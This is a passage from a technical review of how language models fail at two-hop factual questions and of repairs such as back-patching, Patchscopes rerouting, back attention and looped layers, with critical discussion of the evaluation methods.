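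TCR-gold shows that much of the remaining difficulty is in detecting errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, wrong tokens had an average entropy between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on the task. These averages are all below the threshold of 0.3, so TCR probably misses many errors it could correct.

Two controls support the choice of heads. Forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another token helped only slightly in the coin task and reduced accuracy in multiplication and in one of the programs. Choosing heads at random also did worse than choosing them with the classifier. The gains mostly carried over to the two tasks kept for testing, but LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on fruit counting fell from 68.8% to 67.8%.

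TCR raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 60.1% to 64.5%. The gains were smaller on Big-GSM, a set of long mathematical word problems for which Li and colleagues did not retrain the classifier. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.7% to 54.4% on this set, and Phi-3 from 52.5% to 53.9%. They also tried a simpler version of TCR on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on three tasks rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its solutions became about 14% shorter.

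Removing heads might also help with composition failures in which the bridge entity outscores the answer. One could switch off the heads that favour "France" without knowing who the French head of state is or supplying a bridge entity. Li and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably work less often than in the coin task, where the correct name is in the prompt and close to the top of the model's candidates. In composition failures, Biran and colleagues often could not read the correct answer at the last position, and in those cases there may be no correct answer for the removal to reveal.

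## Moving a hidden state back to an earlier layer

In many composition failures, the bridge entity can be read from the model's hidden states, but the model does not go on to retrieve the second fact. Some repairs therefore move a hidden state to where the model may use it better. Because the state comes from the model's own computation, nobody has to supply the bridge entity's name. These repairs also leave the weights unchanged.

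### Rerouting the first hop

Ghandeharioun and colleagues included such a repair in their work on Patchscopes. Their example is "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The second half describes the bridge entity, Microsoft, and the answer is its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In a single-hop question, "Microsoft" would come straight after "The current CEO of". The repair puts the model's own representation of the description there instead.

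The model first processes only "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and the researchers record the last token's hidden state after some source layer. The model then processes only "The current CEO of". After some target layer, the researchers replace the hidden state of "of" with the recorded one, and the model runs its remaining layers and generates up to 20 tokens. If the recorded state represents Microsoft, the model is now completing something close to "The current CEO of Microsoft".

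This is a cleaner test of the second hop than CREME, because CREME's new value may already contain the answer. The source run includes no mention of a chief executive, so there is no particular reason to expect the recorded state to represent Nadella more strongly than anything else associated with Microsoft.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the repair on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. They generated 1,104 two-hop questions from an existing collection of facts and kept the 46 for which Vicuna could answer each hop separately. Vicuna answered 9 of the 46 correctly without the repair (19.57%) and 23 with it (50%), so the repair corrected at least 14 of the 37 failures.

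Putting "Let's think step by step" before the question gave an accuracy of 35.71%, so the repair seems to beat written reasoning. But this baseline was limited to 20 tokens, barely enough for one sentence of reasoning and an answer. It may also have used a slightly different set of questions, because 35.71% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 46 (it would fit 15 out of 42).

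The repair also had many more attempts than the baselines, which had one each. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a question as correct if any combination of source and target layer led to the right answer, and Vicuna 13B's 40 layers give 1,600 combinations.

The questions are also rather similar. In 33 of the 46, the first hop links a food to its country, and the second asks for that country's capital, largest city, language or currency. In many countries the capital is also the largest city. A model that writes 20 tokens about Italy has a fair chance of mentioning Rome, whatever the question was.

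Target layers 6 to 16 worked best, and most source layers could supply a useful state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later target layers fail because the model has already processed the relation "CEO of" and can no longer apply it to a new subject. The repair moved the state to a different position, and on average it worked better when the state also moved to an earlier layer or stayed at the same one.

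The method requires knowing where one hop ends and the other begins. Ghandeharioun and colleagues knew this because they built the questions themselves, and they acknowledge that it gave them an advantage. Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) object in *Auto-Patching* that splitting prompts by hand may not be practical in real applications.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues developed a method that leaves the prompt whole and moves a hidden state only between layers. They call it back-patching. For a position $i$, a source layer $\ell_s$ and an earlier target layer $\ell_t$, it works as follows:

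1. Run the prompt normally and record the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell_s$.
2. Run the same prompt again, up to and including layer $\ell_t$.
3. Overwrite the hidden state at position $i$ with the recorded one.
4. Run the remaining layers and generate text, always choosing the most probable next token.

The third step is

$$h_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

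Suppose a model has 32 layers and the state moves from layer 20 to layer 5. The recorded state has already passed through layers 1 to 20, and it now passes through layers 6 to 32. Layers 6 to 20 process it twice, so the state goes through 47 layers in total. In a model with $L$ layers, moving a state from layer $\ell_s$ to layer $\ell_t$ makes the total $L + \ell_s - \ell_t$. States at other positions still go through 32 layers, although any later position can read the changed state through attention.

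Back-patching is based on the hypothesis in *Hopping Too Late* that the second hop may happen in later layers that do not store the fact it needs. The early layers do store facts, since the model regularly uses them to resolve first hops. In the earlier example, the model identifies Lennon at layer 20, but his marriage is stored in layer 10. Back-patching the state from layer 20 to layer 9 lets layer 10 run again with Lennon already present.

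Biran and colleagues mention several ways a transformer could fail here. It might run out of layers, pass on information before it has finished the first hop, or have only its upper layers left to look up the second fact. Back-patching could help with all of these, so a successful repair doesn't show which one caused the failure.

The method also assumes that an early layer can use a late hidden state. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this, because a late state never reaches an early layer. In the 8-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on symbolic facts, the state representing a bridge entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the state of that entity's own token after layer 1, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in a model trained to run its layers twice.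 A failed back-patch is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since the early layers may have been unable to use the state.

### How many failures it repaired

Biran and colleagues back-patched the hidden state at either the end of the first hop ("Imagine") or the last position ("is"). Using the last position is more convenient because the user doesn't need to know the bridge entity or where the first hop ends.

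The table gives the share of composition failures that at least one pair of layers repaired. The second column gives the number of pairs in which the target layer comes before the source layer.

| Model (number of layers) | Possible pairs | End of first hop | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
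| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

In all four LLaMA models, back-patching repaired more failures at the last position than at the end of the first hop. Biran and colleagues think this may mean that composition in these models breaks down mainly at the last position. In both Pythia models, back-patching repaired more failures at the end of the first hop.

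Most of the differences between the two positions are small. In LLaMA 3 70B, back-patching repaired 344 of 595 failures at the last position and 341 at the end of the first hop. The gap exceeds four percentage points only in LLaMA 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, where the last position does better in one model and the end of the first hop does better in the other.

The repair rates also show no sign of a connection with the delays that Biran and colleagues measured with Patchscopes. If late resolution of the first hop were the main problem, back-patching at the end of the first hop should help most in models whose failures show the longest delay. But LLaMA 3 8B had the longest delay and one of the lowest repair rates, while Pythia 6.9B had no delay and the highest repair rate. Six models are too few to rule out a connection.

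### Which layers worked

Biran and colleagues plotted the successful pairs of source and target layers as heat-maps. In LLaMA 2 13B, when they moved hidden states from the end of the first hop, most successes came from low source layers, and high target layers never worked. They suggest that moving these states gives the model a better chance of completing the first hop, and that a high target leaves too few layers for the rest of the computation.

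This differs from the original idea of returning a bridge entity the model has already identified to the layers that store the second fact. If the source layer is low, the model may not have identified Lennon yet, and the back-patch may just give it more layers to do so.

The Patchscopes readings suggest another reason why low source layers worked best. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity from late-layer states at the end of the first hop almost only by inserting those states after the final layer, which amounts to applying the logit lens. Earlier layers apparently could not decode the late states. If so, back-patching a late state would help little even if it clearly represented Lennon.

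At the last position, however, most successes came from moving a state from an upper layer to a low one. Biran and colleagues note that the model usually resolves the second hop in these upper layers. They argue that moving the state back gives the model more layers in which to complete this hop, and access to facts stored only in the lower layers. This explanation is closer to the "hopping too late" hypothesis.

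However, a late state at the last position may already contain the final answer. Patchscopes recovered the answer there in 33 to 65% of the failures, and back-patching at that position repaired 36 to 62%. Biran and colleagues don't report how much these two groups overlap. If they are largely the same questions, back-patching may often strengthen an answer that the model had already found but did not output, and the lower layers would not have to look anything up.

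Liu and colleagues instead propose that a model recalls facts about all the hops to some degree in its shallow layers, and that later attention layers extract the answer. On this view, composition can fail when the shallow layers recall too little about the later hops, and back-patching restores some of the missing information. Low target layers should work well under this explanation too, so the heat-map for the last position fits both explanations.

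### One success in 500 attempts

The repair rates depend on oracle selection. For each failed question, Biran and colleagues checked whether any pair of layers produced the known correct answer. Someone who did not know the answer would have up to 496 continuations from a 32-layer model, one for each pair of layers, and no way to tell which, if any, were correct.

With this many attempts, even very unlikely successes add up. Suppose that each of 500 attempts independently has a 0.1% chance of producing the correct answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is

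$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

This is roughly the rate for LLaMA 3 8B at the end of the first hop. Random guessing can exceed a 0.1% success rate when the answer belongs to a small category. If a back-patch only made the model name a random country, each attempt would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being right, and at least one of 500 independent attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

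Real attempts are not independent, because a hidden state usually changes only a little from one layer to the next. Moving the state from layer 20 to layer 5 will often have the same effect as moving it from layer 21 to layer 5. If the 500 pairs formed 20 groups whose members always gave the same answer, there would be only 20 independent attempts. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 2%.

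Questions also differ in difficulty. For some, the correct answer may be a close second in the model's prediction, so that many patches bring it to the top, while for others there may be no patch that works. If every pair repaired the same one of 100 failed questions and no pair repaired the other 99, then 1% of attempts would succeed and 1% of questions would count as repaired. If the attempts were instead independent, with the same 1% average success rate, more than 99% of questions would count as repaired.

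The calculation therefore doesn't show that the repairs were luck, and some of the results fit poorly with luck alone. LLaMA 2 13B has 780 pairs compared with 496 in LLaMA 2 7B, but back-patching repaired fewer of its failures. If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance of accidental success, trying all 3,160 pairs in LLaMA 3 70B would repair 96% of its failures, far more than the 57 to 58% that Biran and colleagues found. But that chance may differ between models, so this comparison can't rule out luck.

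Biran and colleagues report no baseline for the repair rate in the main text or the appendices. They could have inserted random vectors of the same size, or states from unrelated questions, at the same positions and layers. A repair rate of 40% would be impressive if these insertions had repaired 5% of the failures under the same rule, but it would mean little if they had repaired 35%. The heat-maps in the appendices cover all six models but show only results from real back-patches.

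Another useful baseline would be to sample 500 answers from the unchanged model and count how often at least one is correct. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, this would succeed more than 99% of the time. Both methods would get the same number of attempts, although back-patching always chooses the most probable token, so its attempts differ only in the layers used. A back-patch also gives the model extra computation, which might help regardless of the state's content. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) includes a control for this in models that process images.

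The heat-maps show each pair's share of all successes, so a question that 200 pairs repaired counts 200 times as much as a question that one pair repaired. They don't show how many pairs worked for each question. That number would be informative even without a baseline, because a repair that works with a large block of neighbouring pairs is unlikely to be an accident, whereas one that works with only a single isolated pair may well be.

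Later studies use oracle selection on a much larger scale. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) treat the layers of a pretrained model as separate modules that they can skip, repeat or rearrange. They search for a good sequence of layers for each question in a set of mathematics and commonsense benchmarks. A 32-layer model allows about $10^{48}$ sequences of length 32 alone, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of them, but it still has far more options to choose from than back-patching does.

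*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) counts a sequence of layers as valid for a question if it gives the correct prediction. It describes its search only as a diagnostic tool to find out whether such sequences exist, not as a practical way to answer questions. The results of Biran and colleagues are best read in the same way. They put an upper limit on how many failures could be repaired by choosing the best single pair of layers for each question, and a realistic method of choosing would repair fewer.

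### The effect on correct answers

Biran and colleagues also applied back-patching to questions that the models had already answered correctly. They report that it preserved 100% of the correct answers in every model and at both positions. However, they again counted a question as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer, so this result does not show that the method is harmless.

Under this rule, a method can score 100% even if it ruins each correct answer with 495 of the 496 layer pairs, because one pair that preserves the answer is enough. This is easy to achieve, since some back-patches move a state by just one layer and may barely change it.

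Measuring the harm would require choosing a pair of layers in advance and counting how many correct answers become wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and one pair repairs 10 of the 40 failures. If that pair also spoils 10 of the 60 correct answers, accuracy stays at 60%. Under the rule that Biran and colleagues used, the method would still appear to repair a quarter of the failures without spoiling any correct answers.

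Results on repeated layers suggest that the harm could be large for some pairs of layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests running a block of consecutive layers a second time in a pretrained model, which amounts to back-patching every position at once. In the model it examines, accuracy collapses if the block contains layers from both before and after layer 6, while repeating a block in the middle, layers 18 to 22, slightly improves accuracy. The usual back-patching changes only one position, so it may do less damage, but the choice of layers probably matters there too.

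Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis and consider it impractical for answering questions, because only some of the patches give the correct answer. They think an efficient way to choose the layers beforehand could make it practical, but expect chain of thought to remain far more effective. Jan and colleagues fixed one pair of layers in advance, from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and used a classifier to choose the positions. This raised accuracy on a set of two-hop questions from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% for chain of thought.

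## Building the backward route into the model

Back-patching is practical only with a substitute for oracle selection. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier to decide what to copy. Others add a component that carries information from high layers to low ones, or build models that run the same layers several times.

### A classifier that decides what to copy

Auto-Patch, a method by Jan and colleagues, runs a question through LLaMA 2 7B and uses a classifier to select positions based on their hidden states after layer 15. It then runs the question again, replacing the layer 8 state at each selected position with the layer 15 state from the first run.

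To train the classifier, they took 1,024 two-hop questions from the multi-hop benchmark MuSiQue. For every position in every question, they copied the state at that position alone and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. This gave 24,912 examples, each with a hidden state and a yes-or-no label. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, on these examples.

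The labels record whether the answer was correct after the patch, not whether the patch made it correct. Only 23% of the examples are labelled "yes", and the unpatched model already solved 18.45% of the questions. Copying a single state probably leaves many answers unchanged, so a large share of the "yes" examples may come from questions that needed no repair. The classifier could then learn to recognise easy questions instead of useful patches.

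The classifier was right on 81% of held-out examples, but always predicting "no" would have been right on 76%. When Jan and colleagues applied it to the questions, it predicted "yes" at all but one or two positions per question. The exceptions were usually the marker that opens the text, a token for unknown text, or a full stop. Auto-Patch therefore runs layers 9 to 15 a second time on nearly the whole question. The training examples never covered this situation, since each of them changed only one position.

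Auto-Patch solved about 53 more of the 1,024 questions than the unpatched model, a little over half of the gain from written reasoning. How much the classifier contributed is unclear. Jan and colleagues write that it did better than random choices, but they give no figure. Copying every position except the first, without a classifier, would be a more informative control. The classifier's training examples also came from the same 1,024 questions, though this could have helped only a little because the classifier approves nearly everything.

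MuSiQue normally supplies paragraphs that contain the needed facts, but here the model saw only the question, about 24 tokens long. It had to recall both facts from its weights, as in the experiments on back-patching. Unlike Biran and colleagues, Jan and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions whose single hops the model could answer. Many of the remaining errors may therefore reflect missing knowledge, which moving hidden states cannot repair.

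The choice of layers may also have limited the method's success. In a smaller experiment with 128 questions, they kept the source and target five layers apart and moved both up through the network. Patching worked best when the source was between layers 10 and 12, but the main test used layer 15.

### Letting low layers attend to high ones

Yu and colleagues attributed many failures to information about the bridge entity reaching the last position too late for the second hop. Their remedy, back attention, lets a low layer use information from higher layers.

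In ordinary attention, each position computes a query, which describes what it is looking for, and compares it with a key at every position it can see. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value it receives. Queries, keys and values all come from the same layer. Back attention takes the queries from a low layer and the keys and values from higher ones:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W_Q)(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(h_{\text{high}}W_V)\,W_O$$

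Here $h_{\text{low}}$ contains the hidden states at the low layer, $h_{\text{high}}$ contains those at the higher layers, and $d$ is the length of a query vector. The four matrices are new and must be trained. The higher states don't exist until the model has processed the prompt, so the model first runs normally. It then computes $B$, adds it to the hidden states at the low layer, and runs again from that layer.

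When Yu and colleagues added back attention to layer 6 of a pretrained model, $h_{\text{high}}$ included the states of all positions from layer 6 to the last layer. The softmax weights select which layers and positions to use for each question, replacing oracle selection. Back attention can also combine several states and move information between positions, which back-patching cannot do. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can convert a late state into a form that early layers can use.

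For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained component copied information mainly from layers 27–30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position. This is the route needed according to the diagnosis, though it is only one example.

Yu and colleagues first tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch to add two or three numbers between 0 and 99. Accuracy was 83.8% with one layer, 93.8% with one layer and back attention, and 92.5% with two layers. The model with back attention had 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model. Its second run gives it roughly as many processing steps as a second layer would, so the result shows that a model can learn to use the backward route, but it provides little evidence about recalling facts.

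They then inserted back attention into Llama 7B and trained only the new matrices, using sums of three numbers. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to a peak of 93.2% at layer 6. It fluctuated at lower layers and declined steadily at higher ones, so they chose layer 6 for the other models too. The table compares those models before and after the change on two-hop questions, arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) and yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA).

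| Model | Two-hop questions | MultiArith | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% → 47.8% | 21.1% → 88.9% | 65.1% → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% → 42.7% | 30.0% → 86.2% | 65.4% → 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% → 37.0% | 15.0% → 52.8% | 62.0% → 86.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% → 40.1% | 26.1% → 47.2% | 71.5% → 87.8% |

These are by far the largest gains in plain accuracy that any method in this line of work has reported on two-hop questions. But they compare models that had no training on the task with models fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning alone can teach a model to give a short answer in the expected form, or which answers are common in the dataset. The jump on MultiArith from 21% to 89% suggests that something like this happened, because the model could probably already do most of the arithmetic in these simple word problems.

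Neither the preprint nor the published version compares back attention with ordinary fine-tuning of the same number of parameters, so the backward route's share of the improvement is unknown. The best control would keep the new matrices and the second run but take the keys and values from layer 6 itself. If accuracy on two-hop questions then rose from 11.5% to 40%, the backward route would account for only about 8 of the 36 points that Llama 3 8B gained.

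The preprint gives the size of the new matrices as 0.002% of Llama 3's 8 billion parameters, or about 160,000, which seems too low. The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so four matrices would be this small only if queries, keys and values had about ten dimensions each. The intended figure may have been 0.002 as a fraction, or 0.2%, which would fit about a thousand dimensions. That is still a small addition, but a control would have to match the true size.

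### Why a second pass through the same layers should help

Looped models go further by building layer reuse into the architecture. The case for them goes back to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-hop chains in it used only 95% of the facts.

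The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2% of new chains correctly. After around 50 times as much training, it answered new chains from the 95% almost perfectly. This long delay between fitting the data and generalising from it is called grokking. On chains built from the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

The amount a model has to store helps to explain both results. In one setting, the training data contained about 274,000 chains. Memorising them all, along with the single facts, would take some 314,000 stored items. A model that combines facts needs each fact in its lower layers for the first hop, and a second copy in its upper layers if the fact also serves as a second hop. That makes 80,000 copies at most. Training penalises large weights, so it slowly favours combining facts, which requires less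 storage. But it doesn't push the model to store a second copy of a fact that never serves as a second hop during training.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. In this task, it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

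If the upper layers have the same weights as the lower ones, every fact is available at both depths. A model that identifies Lennon late in the first pass can still look up his marriage in the second. When Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of their model the same weights as the first four, it learned to combine the held-out facts, but much more slowly than the others.

Zhang and colleagues used the same sharing scheme to repair their standard model's failures on chains whose second fact it had seen only on its own. The looped version answered 97% of these chains correctly if the first fact had appeared in training chains, and 84% if neither fact had. A model with a Llama-style design scored 83% and 54%. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, the two designs scored between 62% and 79%.

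### Looped models trained on two-hop questions

In these experiments, a looped model still has as many processing steps as the standard one, so the benefit must come from sharing. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this directly with a block of four layers that the model runs one, two, four or eight times:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)})$$

The function $f$ stands for the whole block, and $h^{(r)}$ for the hidden states after $r$ loops. The dataset was the same size as that of Wang and colleagues, with the same 5% of facts held out. The model learned to combine the held-out facts after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. A standard 8-layer model, which uses as much computation as two loops, never got above zero accuracy on questions that combine these facts. The logit lens showed that the standard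 model could find the bridge entity for these questions but failed at the second hop.

More loops can also help with longer chains. Models trained on chains of up to 12 hops could answer chains of up to 19 hops when Kohli and colleagues let them run more loops than in training. But too many loops made the answers worse, because the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor peaked and then shrank. This brings back a mild form of the selection problem, because the number of loops has to be chosen. Their rule stops once the prediction has low entropy and hardly changes from one loop to the next, so it doesn't need the correct answer.

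Sharing weights is not always enough. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *DiscoLoop*, with two separate sets of 500 entities. The training data included all the single facts about both sets, but chains only for the first. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new chains about the first set but only 8.3% of chains about the second. A standard model with the same amount of computation and twice as many layers to store facts in scored under 20% on the first set and about zero on the second.

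The looped model completed the first hop successfully. After one loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1, even for the second set. But the hidden state had little similarity to the entity's embedding, the vector that represents the entity when it appears in the prompt. Their cosine similarity was 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. The block therefore received the bridge entity in the second loop in a different form than it would have received from the prompt.

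To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues changed the hidden state $h$ at the end of the first hop between the two loops, without any further training:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e$$

The vector $e$ is the normalised embedding of the token that the logit lens ranks first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with $\alpha$ around 0.5 it approached 100% on both sets. The operation resembles memory injection, but the model supplies the name itself. It works well here partly because every entity is a single token and the model identifies it almost perfectly after one loop. In an ordinary language model, "John Lennon" is more than one token, and the model identifies him less reliably.

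This result also helps to explain why Kohli's group had more success with a plain loop. Their held-out facts concerned entities that appeared in many other chains, so the model had practised using those entities as bridges. The model in *DiscoLoop* had no such practice with the entities in the second set. The amount of training data may matter too. Fu and colleagues used two training chains for each fact in the first set, compared with about seven in the other studies, and Wang and colleagues had found that a lower ratio of chains to facts slows generalisation.

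DiscoLoop builds the correction into the model. Between loops, it adds to each hidden state an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the logit lens gives them. This requires no knowledge of where the first hop ends. The resulting model was nearly perfect on both sets. With the same kind of facts written in English, it reached about 95% on the second set. The researchers also pretrained three models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven general benchmarks and the plain loop 49.3%, a small difference on tests that do not measure two-hop recall.

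A model that has learned to combine one set of facts may not do as well with facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers with shared weights that had learned to combine facts through the bridge entity were worse than expected at doing so with new facts.

### A pretrained looped model

All of these two-hop results come from small models trained on artificial or narrow data. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) studied Ouro, a family of looped language models pretrained on ordinary text. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times for each token and can give a prediction after every loop. The prompts described four people, four boxes and four colours, and ended with a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The model chose among the four colours.

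Between the first and third loops, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 93.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 99.5% in the 2.6-billion one. After one loop, both models already scored above 95% on single-hop questions about the same scenes, so the additional loops helped mainly with combining the facts.

Mu and Wang then moved information backwards, much as back-patching does. They copied the attention queries at the last position from the third loop into the same layers and heads of the first loop. Among questions that the model got wrong after one loop but right after three, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Using queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours.

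Both loops use the same weights, so each query has an obvious destination and the researchers didn't need to search over pairs of layers. They fixed the whole procedure before the first experiment, so these rates don't depend on oracle selection. However, the rates cover only questions that the third loop had already solved, and they don't measure how many correct answers the same change would make wrong.

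The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether looping gives a pretrained model better access to facts in its weights. On more natural questions, the transfer corrected fewer errors in the larger model and almost none in the smaller one.

### What each route costs

These methods all use correct answers during training, but none of them needs to be given the bridge entity, the answer or the end of the first hop with a new question. The table compares their other requirements.

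| Method | Computation, relative to one ordinary run | Training | Result on two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Patch | 1.2 to 2 times | a small classifier for an existing model | 5 points above the unpatched model |
| Back attention | about 1.8 times | new matrices in an existing model | 31 to 36 points above the model without fine-tuning |
| Looped layers | one run of the block per loop | usually the whole model, from the start | combines facts never seen in chains, where standard models score about zero |

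The amount of computation depends on which layers each method uses. Auto-Patch could stop its first run at layer 15 and start its second at layer 9, which would take 39 layers in total instead of the 32 in a single ordinary run, although two complete runs are simpler. Back attention needs a full first run because it draws on the last layer, and it then repeats most of the network from layer 6.

Written reasoning needs another run through the model for every token, and the model has to keep those tokens in memory. Extra steps in a looped model take more time but don't increase peak memory, as Chen (2026) points out in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*. Looping saves the most memory when a system serves many questions at once.

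A less obvious drawback of looping is that a model that reuses its weights has fewer of them in which to store facts than a standard model of the same depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that looped models can solve some multi-step problems with far fewer parameters, but Kohli and colleagues note that its experiments also found a loss in memorisation. For two-hop questions about the real world, looping could give a model better access to its stored facts but leave it with fewer of them.

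Auto-Patch and back attention have the practical advantage of working with existing models. A standard model might also learn to loop if its developers continued its pretraining with repeated layers. Fu and colleagues call this an important next step because it would show whether a large model can benefit from looping without being retrained from scratch.

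## Writing new facts where the second hop can use them

Models can also fail to combine facts when they have just learned one of them. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal, then asked it for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome". After edits like this one, models state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, but they often can't use it as one step of a two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues named this problem the two-hop curse.

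### The two-hop curse

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts about fictional characters. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. The model could learn from these examples how to combine such facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the single facts. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

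Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered two-hop questions about the 243 chains well when they wrote out their reasoning, and no better than chance when they didn't. The two open models assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from a different question, so training had not moved them even slightly towards the right answer.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model fails because it stores the two facts in the wrong order of layers. To force the right order, they trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts with only layers 0 to 12 free to change, then on the second facts with only layers 12 to 24 free, and finally on the two-hop questions with all layers free. They went through this sequence twice. The model still failed to combine the facts, and its loss on the test questions stayed close to chance.

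The right layer order is not enough, because freezing layers only controls which weights change. Layers 12 to 24 learned where Hay was born from prompts that contain the word "Hay". The two-hop question contains "Russ's spouse" instead, and the procedure does not ensure that the lower layers represent that phrase the way they represent "Hay".

Balesni and colleagues also supervised the hidden states directly, by adding a penalty on the state after layer 10 at the end of the first hop. One version of the penalty was low if the logit lens could read the bridge entity from the state, and the other was low if the state resembled the bridge entity's input embedding. Neither version improved two-hop accuracy.

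This experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model learned to represent new bridge entities there, because it never did. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the penalty does nothing to make later layers use the bridge entity.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when the second fact came from pretraining. Llama 3 8B learned facts from 17 small datasets, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then had to answer questions such as who created that language. It knew roughly 65% of the second facts and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

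Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the bridge entity's two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a state that makes "Hay" the next word. The second hop needs a state that works like the word "Hay" in a prompt, and the state the model has learned to produce may be useless for that.

### Why a model may need the same fact twice

Suppose that someone edits a model so that the capital of Spain is Hartford instead of Madrid. The new fact can be the first hop of a question or the second:

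- **First hop:** "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". The word "Spain" is in the prompt, so the early layers can look up its capital at that position. Later layers then look up the mayor of Hartford.
- **Second hop:** "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The word "Spain" is missing, and the model has to work it out from "Barcelona". By the time it has done so, the early layers have already run. A later layer has to supply the capital, and if the edit changed only the early layers, the answer is still "Madrid".

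A standard transformer that answers both questions this way needs a copy of the fact at each depth, whereas looped layers can use the same copy twice.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tests for a second copy of each fact by measuring how much a model can store. Earlier work had found that transformers store at most about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. A model that has to store every fact twice should therefore reach its capacity with half as many facts.

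If 1,000 people each have 17 relations, such as "mother" and "boss", and every relation points to a random person, each fact takes about 10 bits to store because it picks one person out of 1,000. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 85,000 parameters to store each fact once (170,000 bits), 170,000 parameters to store each fact twice (340,000 bits), and 1.4 million parameters to memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately (2.9 million bits).

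Johnston and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with up to 15 million parameters, on such data. The measured capacity fitted two stored copies of the facts much better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the capacity fitted a single copy. The measurement is rough, because the same models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-hop questions instead of 2. Linear probes trained to find the bridge entity in the hidden states also did not confirm the result.

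Johnston and colleagues found clearer evidence by testing models on held-out questions. The models saw every fact as a single-hop question, but some facts were left out of one of the two positions in the two-hop training questions. Without written reasoning, the models could not use a fact in a position where they had never seen it. The 8-layer transformer of Zhang and colleagues also failed to use such facts as second hops, but late in training it learned to use them as first hops.

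### Editing shallow and deep layers

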